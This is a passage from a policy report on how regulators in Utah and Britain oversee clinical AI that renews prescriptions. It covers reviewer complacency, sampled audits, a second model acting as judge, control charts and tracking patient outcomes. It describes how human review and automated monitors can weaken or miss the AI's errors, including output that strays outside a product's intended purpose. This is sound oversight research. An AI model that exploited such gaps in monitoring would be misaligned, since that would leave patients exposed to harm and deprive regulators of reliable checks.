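The MHRA, Britain's medical device regulator, has discussed these problems more directly than any other regulator. In its AI Airlock sandbox, it works with companies to examine how the rules for medical devices work when the device is AI. The sandbox's second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and took seven products from 51 applications. Three of those products led the MHRA to warn in its report against treating human oversight as a "fixed" safety control, because users may check a device less closely as they come to trust it.

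TORTUS listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical notes. Its precision in real use, broadly the share of its output that was correct, was 0.989. People at an MHRA workshop pointed out that clinicians who see such consistent results may stop reading closely, which makes the remaining errors harder to catch. Those errors can include content outside the product's intended purpose as well as misheard words. About 39% of real-world notes showed signs of such content without active controls on the software, and 20% did with them.

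NHS England's Safe Summarisation tool condenses patient records for clinicians, who can edit each summary and rate its quality. In a February 2026 discussion described in MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, participants doubted that this review would remain an effective safeguard as clinicians got used to the tool. If they are right, review would weaken without anyone deciding to reduce it. Participants blamed the interaction of software, workload and clinical setting more than individual carelessness.

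DeepX AI's product helps assess possible skin cancers in pharmacies. It raised the question closest to Utah's: could a company reduce clinicians' confirmation of the AI's results in stages, under a plan agreed in advance? Such a plan, called a predetermined change control plan, lets a company make specified changes without a full new assessment each time. The MHRA observed that removing the clinician's confirmation can change a device's risks, and even its legal classification, if the software stays the same. Workshop participants thought reducing oversight would more likely than not count as a significant change, which can require a new assessment.

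The MHRA made recommendations to three groups:

- **Regulators.** The MHRA itself should consider guidance on when human review is meaningful, how to demonstrate that, and how to tell when it has become less effective.
- **Manufacturers.** Companies should test whether the proposed oversight works for their product, then keep monitoring it in use. Where review is meant to control a risk, they should consider tracking reviewers' behaviour.
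- **Approved bodies.** The organisations that certify devices should consider how to assess the adequacy of oversight over a product's whole life.

Monitoring could include how long reviewers spend on each case and how much they edit. Both are easy to measure but ambiguous. A physician may get faster through carelessness or practice, and the doctors in the message experiment often edited a draft without fixing its error.

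The finding rests mainly on expert judgment. The MHRA gives no measurements of clinicians checking less over time, and the Safe Summarisation work used synthetic data, according to the NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*. The mammogram experiment makes the concern plausible, but it didn't follow radiologists over months of use. More evidence may come from the Airlock's third phase, which opened in October 2026 and focuses on monitoring and oversight of devices after launch. The existing reports aren't formal guidance, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page.

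### How much harm gets through

The following example uses invented figures, not data from Utah, to show how much the catch rate matters. Suppose an AI makes one harmful error in every 200 renewals, or 50 in 10,000.

| Share of harmful errors that reviewers catch | Harmful renewals that reach patients | Extra harmful renewals if review ends | Reviews needed to catch one | Chance of finding none in 250 cases |
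|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 45 | 222 | 32% |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 400 | 53% |
| 10% | 45 | 5 | 2,000 | 88% |

Ending review would increase the number of harmful cases from 5 to 50 if reviewers had been catching 90% of the AI's harmful errors, but only from 45 to 50 if they had been catching 10%. At three minutes per review, a physician would need about 11 hours to catch one harmful error at the 90% rate and 100 hours at the 10% rate.

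Review also causes some harm. If reviewers wrongly held up 2% of the sound renewals, 199 patients would wait needlessly for their medicine. That is about four needless delays for each harmful error caught if reviewers catch 90% of those errors, and about 40 if they catch 10%.

The last column is the most worrying for a regulator because a pilot with poor reviewers has the best chance of earning permission to reduce review. The AI is equally dangerous in every row, but the worst reviewers are the most likely to find nothing wrong in the first 250 cases.

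A more accurate AI can still lead to more harm if its reliability makes reviewers less careful. Suppose an AI makes 50 harmful errors in 10,000 renewals and reviewers catch 90% of them, so five reach patients. If a better AI makes only ten such errors but reviewers catch just 10% of them, nine reach patients.

### Should weak review go?

The case for dropping weak review is that it takes time and money, delays medicine and makes everyone feel safer than they are. Checking AI output can be slow. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient messages in which AI drafts often created more editing work than they saved. Utah reassured the medical board that physicians still reviewed every renewal, but this was reassuring only to the extent that the physicians caught the AI's errors.

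Rajpurkar proposes a middle course for X-rays, in which the AI handles the cases it is confident about and clinicians handle the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure. Clinicians would then spend their time where they are most useful. But this depends on the AI being less confident when it might be wrong. In the apixaban case, if the patient never mentions her aspirin, the missing information could make the AI both mistaken and confident.

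A more basic problem with dropping review because it is weak is that Utah's main evidence for the AI's safety is physicians' verdicts on its decisions. If the physicians miss most errors, removing them does little immediate damage, but their approval is also poor evidence that the AI can work alone. A regulator who accepts that review is weak needs other evidence of safety, such as a trial with independently checked outcomes.

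Others would redesign the review. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then looking for cases where the clinician changed a correct decision to a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues' experiment shows that this reveals harmful changes of mind, even if it doesn't prevent them. Warnings may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, they made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias in a fictitious medical task. Explanations are less promising. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice didn't solve the problem.

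For renewals, the most useful redesign would probably give the physician information the AI doesn't have, such as recent laboratory results or answers from a short call with the patient. This would make each review more expensive, so it makes most sense for drugs like apixaban.

A third view is that even imperfect review is worth keeping because it leaves a person responsible. Patients seem to want human review. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare heard from more than 12,000 people and found broad support for AI, on conditions that included meaningful human oversight. The president of the Royal College of Pharmacy said in the announcement that AI should support professional judgment, not replace it.

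But responsibility protects patients only if the responsible person can prevent the harm. Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal disputes, welcomed the Commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink" when AI goes wrong. She told Healthcare Management that clinicians shouldn't be held responsible for risks they can't realistically manage. A physician with three minutes and an incomplete record is in roughly that position. Keeping such a physician in place mainly gives the patient somebody to blame, and may reduce the pressure on the company that could fix the software.

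The argument from skill is stronger in the long run. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* links heavy reliance on AI to the loss of clinicians' own abilities, and experience seems to protect against bad advice. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the least experienced. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, an experiment on ear infections, medical students were the most easily misled and doctors with at least 11 years' experience were the least. But young doctors who mostly approve an AI's renewals may never gain that experience. They would probably learn more by handling some renewals from scratch, which a health system could arrange whether or not it kept reviewing the AI's decisions.

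Which of these arguments is stronger in Utah depends heavily on the share of the AI's errors that physicians catch. The state could measure this cheaply by planting renewals with known errors. If the physicians caught 25 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 64%, which is precise enough to distinguish a 50% catch rate from 10% or 90%.

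## Checking the AI's decisions once doctors no longer review each one

Several checks remain after doctors in a pilot stop reviewing each decision in advance, but none would count as "meaningful review" under a law Utah officials are drafting. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft, which the Office posted on 24 November 2026 for the next legislative session. Under the draft, the term applies only when a licensed provider evaluates "the specific output for the specific individual" before the output reaches the patient.

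The draft calls a system "directive" if it acts under an approved written protocol before a provider reviews its decision. This seems to describe Doctronic's second phase. A system that prescribes without meaningful review would be "integrated autonomous", which is closer to the third phase, when doctors never see most renewals. The Office is still asking for comments, so these definitions may change.

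### The checks that remain

Most of the checks below come from Doctronic's signed agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. State law requires the audit.

| Check | Who does it | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled review | Physicians, on 5–10% of renewals each month | Errors visible in the AI's record | Errors in the other 90–95% |
| Analysis of escalated cases | Doctronic, every quarter | Needless escalations and their causes | Cases the AI should have escalated but didn't |
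| Monthly report | Doctronic, for the Office | Changes in approvals, agreement and complaints | Harm the company never hears about |
| Pharmacist escalation | The pharmacist who receives the renewal | Drug interactions, high blood pressure | Abnormal test results, new diagnoses |
| Patient escalation | The patient | New symptoms, doubts about the drug | Problems the patient can't feel |
| Automated review | A second AI model, on every conversation | Skipped questions, ignored answers | Facts the patient never gave, mistakes both models make |
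| State audit | The Office, with outside firms in some pilots | Wrong figures, broken rules | Anything absent from the company's records |

Pharmacists have the best chance of stopping a bad renewal in time, partly because they know which other medicines they are dispensing to the patient, as Drug Topics notes. But a patient may use two pharmacies, and a busy pharmacist may not take the patient's blood pressure. Pharmacists who have doubts refer the case to one of Doctronic's own physicians.

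If pharmacists and patients rarely ask for a physician, the renewals may be sound, or pharmacists may assume that somebody else has checked them. A sudden rise in requests would be more informative, especially if they concerned the same drug.

The monthly report to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives the number of requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. It must also include redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases. The agreement doesn't explicitly require separate figures for each drug or software version, although the Office can ask for them. In the pilot's early months, the Office and Doctronic agreed to narrow the data collection to core safety measures and add economic and public health outcomes later.

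### How much a sample can find

Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals a month and one in 200 is bad, which makes about five bad renewals a month. The chance that a random sample of n renewals contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.995^n

| Renewals sampled each month | Chance of including a bad one | Average wait for the first | Bad renewals issued by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 22% | 4.5 months | 23 |
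| 100 (10%) | 39% | 2.5 months | 13 |
| 250 (25%) | 71% | 1.4 months | 7 |
| 600 (60%) | 95% | 1.1 months | 5 |

These figures hold only if doctors recognise every bad renewal in the sample. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding one in a given month with a 5% sample is 12%, and the average wait to find one grows to eight and a half months.

Checking a small sample is also a slow way to detect a sharp decline in the AI's performance. If the rate of bad renewals quadrupled to one in 50, a sample of 50 would still contain none about 36% of the time.

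The number of cases reviewed matters much more than the percentage. Under a 5% rule, a pilot with 100 renewals a month would review five, and would have about a 2.5% chance of including a bad renewal. A minimum count would prevent this, for example 100 cases, or every renewal if there are fewer than 100.

When a doctor finds a bad renewal in a 5% sample, they should do more than phone that patient, because each one found represents roughly 20 among all renewals. Doctronic could also search its decision log for other patients with the same drug and warning sign, although its agreement doesn't require it to.

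### Sampling the riskier cases

Doctors who review a random sample spend most of their time on renewals that were unlikely to hurt anyone. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 monthly renewals are high-risk because they involve blood thinners or patients who take many medicines, and these 100 include four of the five bad renewals. Doctors have time to review 100 cases.

If they pick the 100 at random, they have a 39% chance of including a bad one. If they review 80 high-risk renewals and 20 others, the chance of missing all of them is

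0.96^80 × (1 − 1/900)^20 ≈ 0.04

So the same amount of work now has a 96% chance of including at least one. Even with only 50 cases, split 40 and 10, the chance would be about 81%.

This depends on knowing which renewals are riskier. If all five bad renewals were among the 900 supposedly safe ones, the 80/20 split would find at least one of them only about 11% of the time, much worse than a random sample. It is therefore worth choosing part of the sample at random and revising the risk groups as errors appear.

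The state would also have to weight the results by each group's share of all renewals before comparing them with a pass mark. If doctors found three errors in the 80 high-risk cases and none in the other 20, the sample's error rate would be 3%. But high-risk cases make up only a tenth of all renewals, so the estimated error rate for the whole service would be about 0.4%.

The Utah Department of Commerce describes the samples used to check Doctronic and Legion as random. In care pathway pilots such as Nolla's, physicians must also review every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. August AI may be best placed to target reviews further, because KPCW reports that its pilot uses a new formula to rank prescriptions by risk. The same ranking could determine which renewals doctors check.

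### A second model as reviewer

Doctronic's agreement also provides for a large language model to review every patient interaction, an approach known as "LLM as a judge". This is the only check that covers every case without adding to anyone's workload.

A second model could be very useful for choosing which cases a doctor reviews. Suppose it flags four of the month's five bad renewals and wrongly flags 3% of the other 995 (both figures are assumed). The doctor would then read about 34 renewals, four of them bad. A random sample of 34 would contain an average of 0.17 bad renewals.

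The benefit of using a second model to check the AI depends on the two making different mistakes. If both come from the same developer, or were trained on similar data, they may rely on the same outdated advice about a drug. Like a human reviewer, the second model can detect that the AI failed to account for bleeding that a patient reported, but it can't detect a problem that nobody mentioned.

Doctronic hasn't published how many errors its automated reviewer catches, and the agreement doesn't specifically require it to report this. Planting errors in some cases would show how many the reviewer catches, as it would for human reviewers. Doctors should also keep reading some cases that the automated reviewer passed, because otherwise nobody would find the errors it misses.

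### Control charts

A single month's sample is usually too small to show a gradual decline, so combining several months helps. Factories have long done this with control charts, which plot a measurement over time and mark a limit that triggers an investigation when crossed. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is good at detecting small, persistent changes.

Suppose doctors review 100 renewals a month and normally dispute five. The tester allows one extra dispute for ordinary variation and adds anything above six to a running score. Fewer than six disputes reduce the score, but never below zero:

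new score = max(0, old score + disputes − 6)

If the score reaches 6, the chart signals an alarm.

| Month | Disputed renewals | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | +2 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | +1 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | +2 | 6 (alarm) |

No single month here looks alarming, because even with a true dispute rate of 5%, doctors would dispute eight or more renewals in about one month in eight. But four high months in a row are harder to explain by chance.

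With these settings, a service whose true rate stayed at 5% would set off a false alarm about once every four years. If the rate rose to 8%, the alarm would come after three or four months on average. Lowering the alarm line would shorten that delay but cause more false alarms.

The state could track some figures without physician review. Doctronic already reports how many requests its AI accepts. If the AI normally accepts 72% of 1,000 monthly requests, chance alone would typically move that rate by about 1.4 percentage points. A jump to 77% after a software update would be a strong sign that the AI had become more lenient or that its patients had changed. Doctors could then look at the extra approvals.

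Doctronic's agreement provides for real-time monitoring and performance analytics but does not specify a control chart or an alarm line. The State of Utah's slides for the medical board listed checks for model drift (a gradual change in an AI's performance) among the state's long-term ideas for regulation, not among the changes to Doctronic's pilot.

### Why an approval goes stale

Evidence from 250 reviewed cases applies to a particular version of the software, used on particular patients under the medical guidance of the time, all of which can change.

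A company may replace its language model, rewrite the model's instructions or change how readily it approves requests. Stanford law professor Michelle Mello warned in a commentary reported by TechTarget that vendors may be able to make significant changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received.

Medical advice changes too. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force suggested that people who take daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke consider stopping at around 75. Aspirin is on Doctronic's formulary, so software that relied on older guidance might keep renewing it for an 80-year-old without raising the question of whether to stop.

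A change in the mix of patients can make a service more dangerous even if its software stays the same. Suppose the AI makes a bad decision for 0.3% of younger patients and 1.5% of older ones. If the share of older patients rises from 10% to 40%, the overall rate of bad decisions rises from 0.42% to 0.78%.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Repeating the full prior review after every small update would be excessive and might discourage a company from fixing mistakes. As a compromise, a predetermined change control plan lets a company make changes agreed in advance. Under the FDA's guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the company will test and release them, and assess their risks.

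A plan for renewals might sort updates by how much they could affect a decision:

- The company could change the layout of a page and simply record it.
- It would have to pass a fixed set of tests before changing the language model, the questions or the threshold for approval.
- It would return to prior review for any drug it added to the formulary.

The tests would need simulated patients as well as old cases, because old transcripts can show whether a new version reaches a different decision from the same answers, but not which questions it would have asked. A company could then release the new version to a small share of patients, with a doctor checking each renewal in advance, and expand from there.

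Doctronic's signed agreement contains no such plan and no duty to retest after an update, even though the company promises in its proposal to update clinical guidelines and safety parameters regularly and to use clinical outcomes in the AI's training. Doctronic needs written approval to amend the proposal, so it couldn't drop the Surescripts check on its own. But the proposal doesn't tie the approval to a particular model or version, so the company could probably replace the model without asking.

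The state's public summaries of Legion's and Nolla's terms don't mention retesting either, although the full agreements may include it. For Doctronic, the Office could require retesting under its power to impose further safeguards.

### Who checks the company's figures

The company itself collects the figures for nearly all of these checks. The Utah Legislature therefore requires the Office to perform "regular audits" during an agreement. The statute doesn't specify how often audits must happen, how many cases an auditor must examine, or whether a clinician must take part. The Office says it verifies the key figures, starting with safety.

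For the care pathway pilots, the Office says that outside auditing firms and academic health organisations also review decision logs and try to break the system's safeguards. Patients' identities are removed from the logs, which protects privacy but makes it harder to compare a decision with the patient's medical chart. For example, an auditor could confirm that Nolla's AI rejected everyone who said they were pregnant, but not whether every pregnant patient had said so.

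Utah announced a network of third-party evaluators in October 2026. According to FOX 13, the first members include:

- Vega Health
- Clarion AI Partners
- the Coalition for Health AI
- Glacis Technologies
- Empathic Health
- Stanford's Clinical Excellence Research Center.

They assess whether a product meets the state's standards of evidence, what benefit to expect, how the product might fail, and what new evidence could change the decision to approve or reject it. Their main task therefore comes before launch, when the least real-world data is available. However, the Office has also arranged outside validation of the data Doctronic reports.

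The state's public descriptions don't specify who pays the evaluators. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists the evaluators separately from its unpaid clinical reviewers. An evaluator that depends on companies for work has a reason to avoid a reputation for strictness. The state could reduce this pressure by collecting a fee from each company and assigning evaluators to companies.

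Mark Sendak, Vega Health's chief executive, described the evaluators' work at the October announcement. He also sits on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's Clinical AI Advisory Network, which advises the state on proposals. Experts in a small field will often have more than one role, but Vega Health shouldn't evaluate a product that Sendak has already advised the state on.

Independent testing of medical AI has also proved hard to organise nationally. In late 2023 the leaders of the Coalition for Health AI proposed a nationwide network of laboratories to test whether AI products were safe, fair and effective. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that the coalition later abandoned the plan. Utah's network has an advantage because a regulator can require companies to use it.

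### When prior review should come back

The Office could presumably restore prior review at any time under its general power to modify or end a pilot. This power is useful because it covers problems that nobody foresaw. But officials have to notice the problem, agree that it is serious and act against a company they meet every month. Ending a pilot also takes a service away from patients who rely on it, so officials may hesitate when the evidence is worrying but inconclusive.

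The care pathway pilots have a firmer rule, under which full human review automatically resumes after a severe adverse event or a similar failure. Nolla and Expect Fitness must report such events to the state within 24 hours. Because the return to review is automatic, no one has to debate whether to act, but it won't happen if the company never learns of a severe event.

These triggers are all events. Legion's and Nolla's pass marks determine when a pilot may reduce review, but the state's summaries give no figure at which a pilot must restore it. Under the summarised terms, Nolla could advance with 95% agreement, fall to 90% a few months later and keep the reduced level of review unless the Office stepped in. Doctronic's agreement has neither event-based nor numerical triggers.

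Sensible triggers for a renewal pilot might include:

- one missed hard stop, or one serious injury that an independent doctor traces to a renewal
- a control chart that reaches its alarm line
- an update that fails its tests, or that the company released without running them
- a month in which the company didn't complete its sampled reviews.

The main argument against automatic triggers is that some alarms will be false. False alarms do much less damage if the response is temporary and limited. For example, an alarm about steroids could restore prior review for steroids alone until doctors find the cause, while vitamin D renewals continue as before. Companies might also define "serious" narrowly or pressure their reviewers to agree with the AI. Outside reviewers would help with this problem.

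The company would also need enough doctors to resume reviewing every renewal. At three minutes each, reviewing 1,000 renewals a month takes 50 hours. If the service grew to 10,000 a month while doctors checked only a sample, restoring prior review would take 500 hours a month, or about three full-time doctors. A company that had let its reviewers go would have to leave patients waiting for their medicine, which would put officials under pressure not to restore review at all. The Office could require each company to keep enough doctors on call, or cap renewals at the number its doctors could review.

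## Measuring what happens to patients

After prior review ends, most of the remaining checks examine the AI's decisions. They can't show whether patients stay well, because a patient's outcome doesn't depend only on whether the decision was correct. In ARISTOTLE, a 2011 trial comparing apixaban with the older blood thinner warfarin, about 2% of patients on apixaban had a major bleed each year. If an AI correctly renewed apixaban for 1,000 similar patients, about five would have a major bleed within 90 days.

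One bleed therefore doesn't prove that a renewal was wrong. A regulator would need to know whether bleeds are more common among the AI's patients than among similar patients who renew in the usual way. This comparison takes longer than auditing decisions, but it can expose problems that were never in the AI's record, such as kidney disease the patient didn't know about.

### Outcomes worth counting

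| Outcome | Example | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Drug reactions | Fainting on a blood-pressure drug | Patients, clinic and hospital records |
| Emergency visits and hospital admissions | A bleed on apixaban, a stroke after running out of it | Hospital records, insurance claims |
| Missed laboratory tests | No recent thyroid test for a patient on levothyroxine | Laboratory records, insurance claims |
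| Gaps in treatment | Two weeks without lisinopril | Pharmacy records |
| Control of the illness | Blood pressure, or HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months | Clinic records, home readings |

Researchers often measure gaps in medication by the proportion of days covered, which is the number of days a patient had medicine available divided by the number of days in the period. A patient who receives a 90-day supply, runs out for 14 days and then receives another 90-day supply has medicine for 180 of 194 days, or 93%.

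This measure can be misleading on its own. A patient who should have stopped a drug but renews it on time scores 100%, so an AI that approved every request would appear to perform very well. Pharmacy records also don't show whether patients took their medication.

Another possible harm is a missed diagnosis. The American College of Physicians told Utah's medical board that a refill request can be an important chance to spot a worsening condition or a complication of the medicine. If the AI's patients received fewer new diagnoses over the next year than similar clinic patients, they might be healthier, or their illnesses might have gone unnoticed.

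### What Utah collects

The Utah Department of Commerce said when it announced the Doctronic pilot in January 2026 that the pilot was tracking refill timeliness, adherence, access, satisfaction, safety, workflow and cost. The department also hoped to show that AI could prevent avoidable hospital visits. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that it had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases, after safety was better established.

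It makes sense to put safety first, and hospital admissions are a measure of safety. Counting them from the first patient would also show how often patients were admitted while doctors were still approving every renewal. If the state starts counting only after prior review ends, it will have no earlier figure from the same service for comparison.

Doctronic's signed agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy provides for outcome data in three places:

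- Doctronic must report every user complaint it receives, and any adverse health outcome "resulting from" an AI renewal of which it "becomes aware".
- In the third phase, it must review "clinical outcomes" once a year. The agreement doesn't list which ones.
- Within 30 days of the agreement's end, it must send the Office a final report that includes any harm to users, lawsuits and complaints.

Patients can also complain directly to the Office, and Doctronic must tell them how before they request a renewal. None of these terms requires the company to find out which patients went to hospital. The State of Utah's slides for the medical board listed monitoring of adverse outcomes and checks for model drift only as long-term ideas.

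### Why an absence of reports is weak evidence

The Office received no reports of serious safety incidents in the first three months, which is mildly reassuring because the pilot got plenty of press attention and patients knew where to complain. But the state was relying on passive reporting, in which a regulator waits for somebody to report a problem.

Suppose a woman on lisinopril faints because her dose is now too strong, and breaks her hip. The hospital treats the hip, but the Office will hear about the injury only if somebody suspects the tablets, realises that an AI renewed them and contacts Doctronic or the state. If Doctronic hears first, it also has to decide whether the renewal caused the injury. That is hard to judge, and the company has an interest in the answer.

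Even in established systems, most drug reactions go unreported. A 2006 review of 37 studies of voluntary reporting, by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. If bad renewals put five patients in hospital and each case had a 6% chance of reaching the Office, there would be about a 73% chance (0.94^5) that the Office would hear of none of them. Doctronic's patients might report more often because they have a complaint line, but nobody has measured whether they do.

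A better approach is to collect every adverse event, meaning any harm during treatment whether or not the treatment caused it, and have independent doctors judge the cause, as drug trials do. This also makes it easier to recognise when a report of no events is implausible. If 2% of patients on long-term medicines are ordinarily admitted to hospital within 90 days (an assumed figure), a group of 250 would have about five admissions. The chance of none would be under 1%, so a company that reported none probably wasn't checking for them.

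### Active follow-up

In active follow-up, the company or the state looks for harm instead of waiting to hear about it. The simplest method is to contact every patient, perhaps one week, one month and three months after a renewal. The software could ask about new symptoms, hospital visits, missed doses and home blood-pressure readings. An independent nurse could phone patients who report something serious, and a random sample of the rest.

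Pharmacy data would show which medicines patients collected. Doctronic already checks Surescripts before it renews a drug, and a second check three months later could reveal a gap in medication, a changed dose or a new medicine for a side effect. August AI's system will screen for such gaps as part of each request, according to Holland & Knight, so its pilot could at least record how often patients run out.

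Hospital visits are harder for a company to track, but Utah is well placed to find them. The state's Department of Health and Human Services runs a database of claims from many insurers and collects records of hospital stays and emergency visits. FOX 13 reported in October 2026 that the department, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health had joined the state's work on healthcare AI. The state's agreements with the two health systems cover data privacy and AI governance for future pilots. The agreements don't by themselves link Doctronic's patients to hospital records, but these partners could help arrange that.

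Linking means matching a list of the pilot's patients to the other records by name, date of birth and similar details. Doctronic verifies each patient's identity, so the matches should be fairly accurate. With patients' consent, a university or state agency could do the matching and give the company only totals. However, claims data arrive months late, omit uninsured patients and some employers' plans, and rarely include blood-pressure readings.

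Some of those readings could come from the physician visits that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed in May for patients on riskier drugs. The visit for patients on chlorthalidone, for example, would include a blood-pressure check. If Doctronic follows these rules, the Office could collect the results at little extra cost.

### How many patients, and how many months?

This example uses invented figures and makes the following assumptions:

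- 2% of patients go into hospital for any reason within 90 days of an ordinary renewal.
- The state has records of an equally large group of similar clinic patients.
- It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise.
- It waits 90 days after the last patient joins, and another three months for the records to arrive.

If p₁ is the usual admission rate and p₂ is the rate among the AI's patients, the approximate number needed in each group is

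n = 6.18 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

| Admission rate with the AI | Patients needed in each group | Months if 1,000 join each month | Months if 200 join each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (doubled) | 900 | 7 | 10 |
| 3% (up by half) | 3,000 | 9 | 21 |
| 2.5% (up by a quarter) | 10,900 | 17 | 60 |

Only patients whose renewals go out without prior review count toward the sample, because the state wants to know what happens when that review ends. Doctronic's original second phase of 1,000 patients could therefore detect a doubling of admissions but would probably miss a 50% increase.

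Most hospital admissions have nothing to do with a prescription renewal, which makes any effect of the AI harder to detect. If drug problems put 0.2% of patients in hospital and the AI doubled that to 0.4%, the overall admission rate would rise only from 2% to 2.2%, and the state would need about 64,000 patients in each group to detect the increase. It would need about 9,200 in each group if it counted only drug-related admissions, but doctors would have to decide which admissions those were, preferably without knowing who had renewed the prescription.

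Comparing blood pressure would give an answer much sooner than comparing hospital admissions, because every patient has a reading but few are admitted. If the standard deviation between patients is 15 points, about 700 patients in each group would be enough to detect an average rise of two points. This would show whether a large group of patients was getting worse care, but it wouldn't rule out rare injuries.

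### Finding a fair comparison

Patients choose whether to use the AI. This can cause confounding, in which a difference between patients who use it and those who do not looks like an effect of the service.

In this invented example, the AI raises admissions by half in both the healthier and the sicker group. But only 10% of its patients are in the sicker group, compared with 40% of the clinics' patients.

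| Patients | Admission rate after a clinic renewal | Admission rate after an AI renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Healthier | 1% | 1.5% |
| Sicker | 5% | 7.5% |
| All | 2.6% | 2.1% |

Overall, the AI looks safer, even though it is more dangerous for everyone. The bias could also make the AI look more dangerous than it is. The service may attract people who have no regular doctor or have already run out of tablets, and they might do worse than clinic patients however carefully the AI treated them.

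Researchers can reduce confounding by comparing patients of similar age who take the same drug and have similar illnesses and past admissions. They can't match patients on traits that aren't recorded, such as how well someone follows instructions. They can check for remaining differences by comparing an outcome that a renewal shouldn't affect, such as accidental burns. If the AI's patients have far fewer burns, the two groups probably differ in other ways too.

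Escalation creates another bias. According to TechTarget, Doctronic's AI escalated some patients because they needed new laboratory work. Comparing only the patients it approved with all clinic patients would favor the AI, because it had already removed many of the difficult cases. A fair comparison would include everyone who asked for a renewal, and would therefore also count any harm to patients who ran out of medicine while waiting for a physician.

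If a randomised comparison isn't possible, Utah's rule on medication groups allows another kind. Some groups will presumably leave prior review before others. If admissions rise among patients on the drugs that left first, but stay flat among patients whose renewals still get prior review, the change in review is a more likely explanation than a bad flu season.

Patients who drop out of contact can also distort the results. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients answered a survey after three months, and 16 of them, or 2%, had been in hospital. If the rate among the other 200 was 6%, perhaps because some were too ill to reply, the rate for all 1,000 was 2.8%. Linked records help because they cover people who don't answer, although they may miss those who move away or go to hospital in another state.

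### Harm after the twelve months

Some harms take longer to appear than a pilot lasts. A patient whose blood pressure stays slightly too high may have a stroke years later. Alendronate, a bone drug on Doctronic's formulary, can in rare cases cause unusual fractures of the thigh bone. The risk grows with longer use, so doctors often reconsider the drug after about five years. An AI that kept renewing it might cause no visible harm during the pilot.

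Even short-term harm can fall outside the reporting period. A patient who receives a 90-day supply on the last day will still have about 60 days of tablets left when Doctronic's final report is due. The yearly review of clinical outcomes might not happen during the first term, because it belongs to the third phase and a 12-month pilot could easily end before that phase begins.

The state could fix much of this by requiring follow-up to continue after permission to prescribe ends. For example, it could require every participant to fund two more years of record checks by an outside body. Participants would need to set the money aside at the start, since a start-up that leaves the state or fails won't pay later. For harms that take five or ten years to appear, the state would have to rely on what doctors already know about each drug, and on early signs such as blood pressure and missed tests.

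### Different groups of patients

The Office planned to study effects on specific groups of patients when it expanded its data collection. These groups would likely include older people, rural patients, those without a regular doctor and those who use the service in a language other than English. Patients have praised the service's multilingual support, but a mistranslated question about bleeding could be dangerous.

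Changes in admissions take longer to detect in small groups. If 5% of 10,000 patients used the service in Spanish, that group would have 500 patients. Under the assumptions in the first table of admission rates, that is too few for an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of admissions. The state could follow a small group for longer, recruit more of its members or interview all of them instead of a sample.

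A study of renewals will also leave out patients who never receive one because they can't photograph a label or pass the identity check. Counting failed attempts by age and language would show whether the service is widening access or mainly helping people who already manage well online. The Office's proposal to record why patients decline to share their medical records or see a physician would also help, because the reasons include technical barriers and having no previous doctor.

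### TEMPO and ACCESS

Two US federal programmes give more weight to patient outcomes. ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare payment model that began in July 2026, pays organisations to manage long-term conditions using technology. They earn the full payment only if enough patients reach set targets. The targets depend on the condition and include blood pressure, blood sugar, weight, pain, and depression and anxiety scores. The organisations must record each patient's starting point.

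TEMPO, which the FDA announced in December 2025, covers digital devices for use in ACCESS. The agency planned to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. It can decline to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before marketing, while manufacturers collect and report data on how their devices perform in real use.

Each ACCESS organisation must enrol in Medicare and appoint a physician to oversee its care, though software can handle much of the contact with patients. Neither programme changes state law on who may prescribe, so an AI in ACCESS would still need something like Utah's regulatory relief to renew prescriptions on its own.

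Paying for results gives companies a reason to measure them, an incentive that Utah's agreement with Doctronic largely lacks. But improvement after enrolment doesn't prove that the technology worked. People often join a blood-pressure programme after an unusually high reading, and their next reading would tend to be lower anyway. This effect, called regression to the mean, is another reason to have a comparison group. Paying for results would also do little to reveal rare injuries.

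### London Region I

Britain's closest equivalent is London Region I, which is due to run until December 2028. In its first phase, up to ten manufacturers will use AI medical devices in live NHS settings under the regulator's oversight, according to MHRA's *Pioneering AI health innovations regulatory sandbox launched*. NHS England and London's health innovation networks are partners. The aim is "outcomes-based deployment" that produces evidence on safety and effectiveness and a clearer route to wider use.

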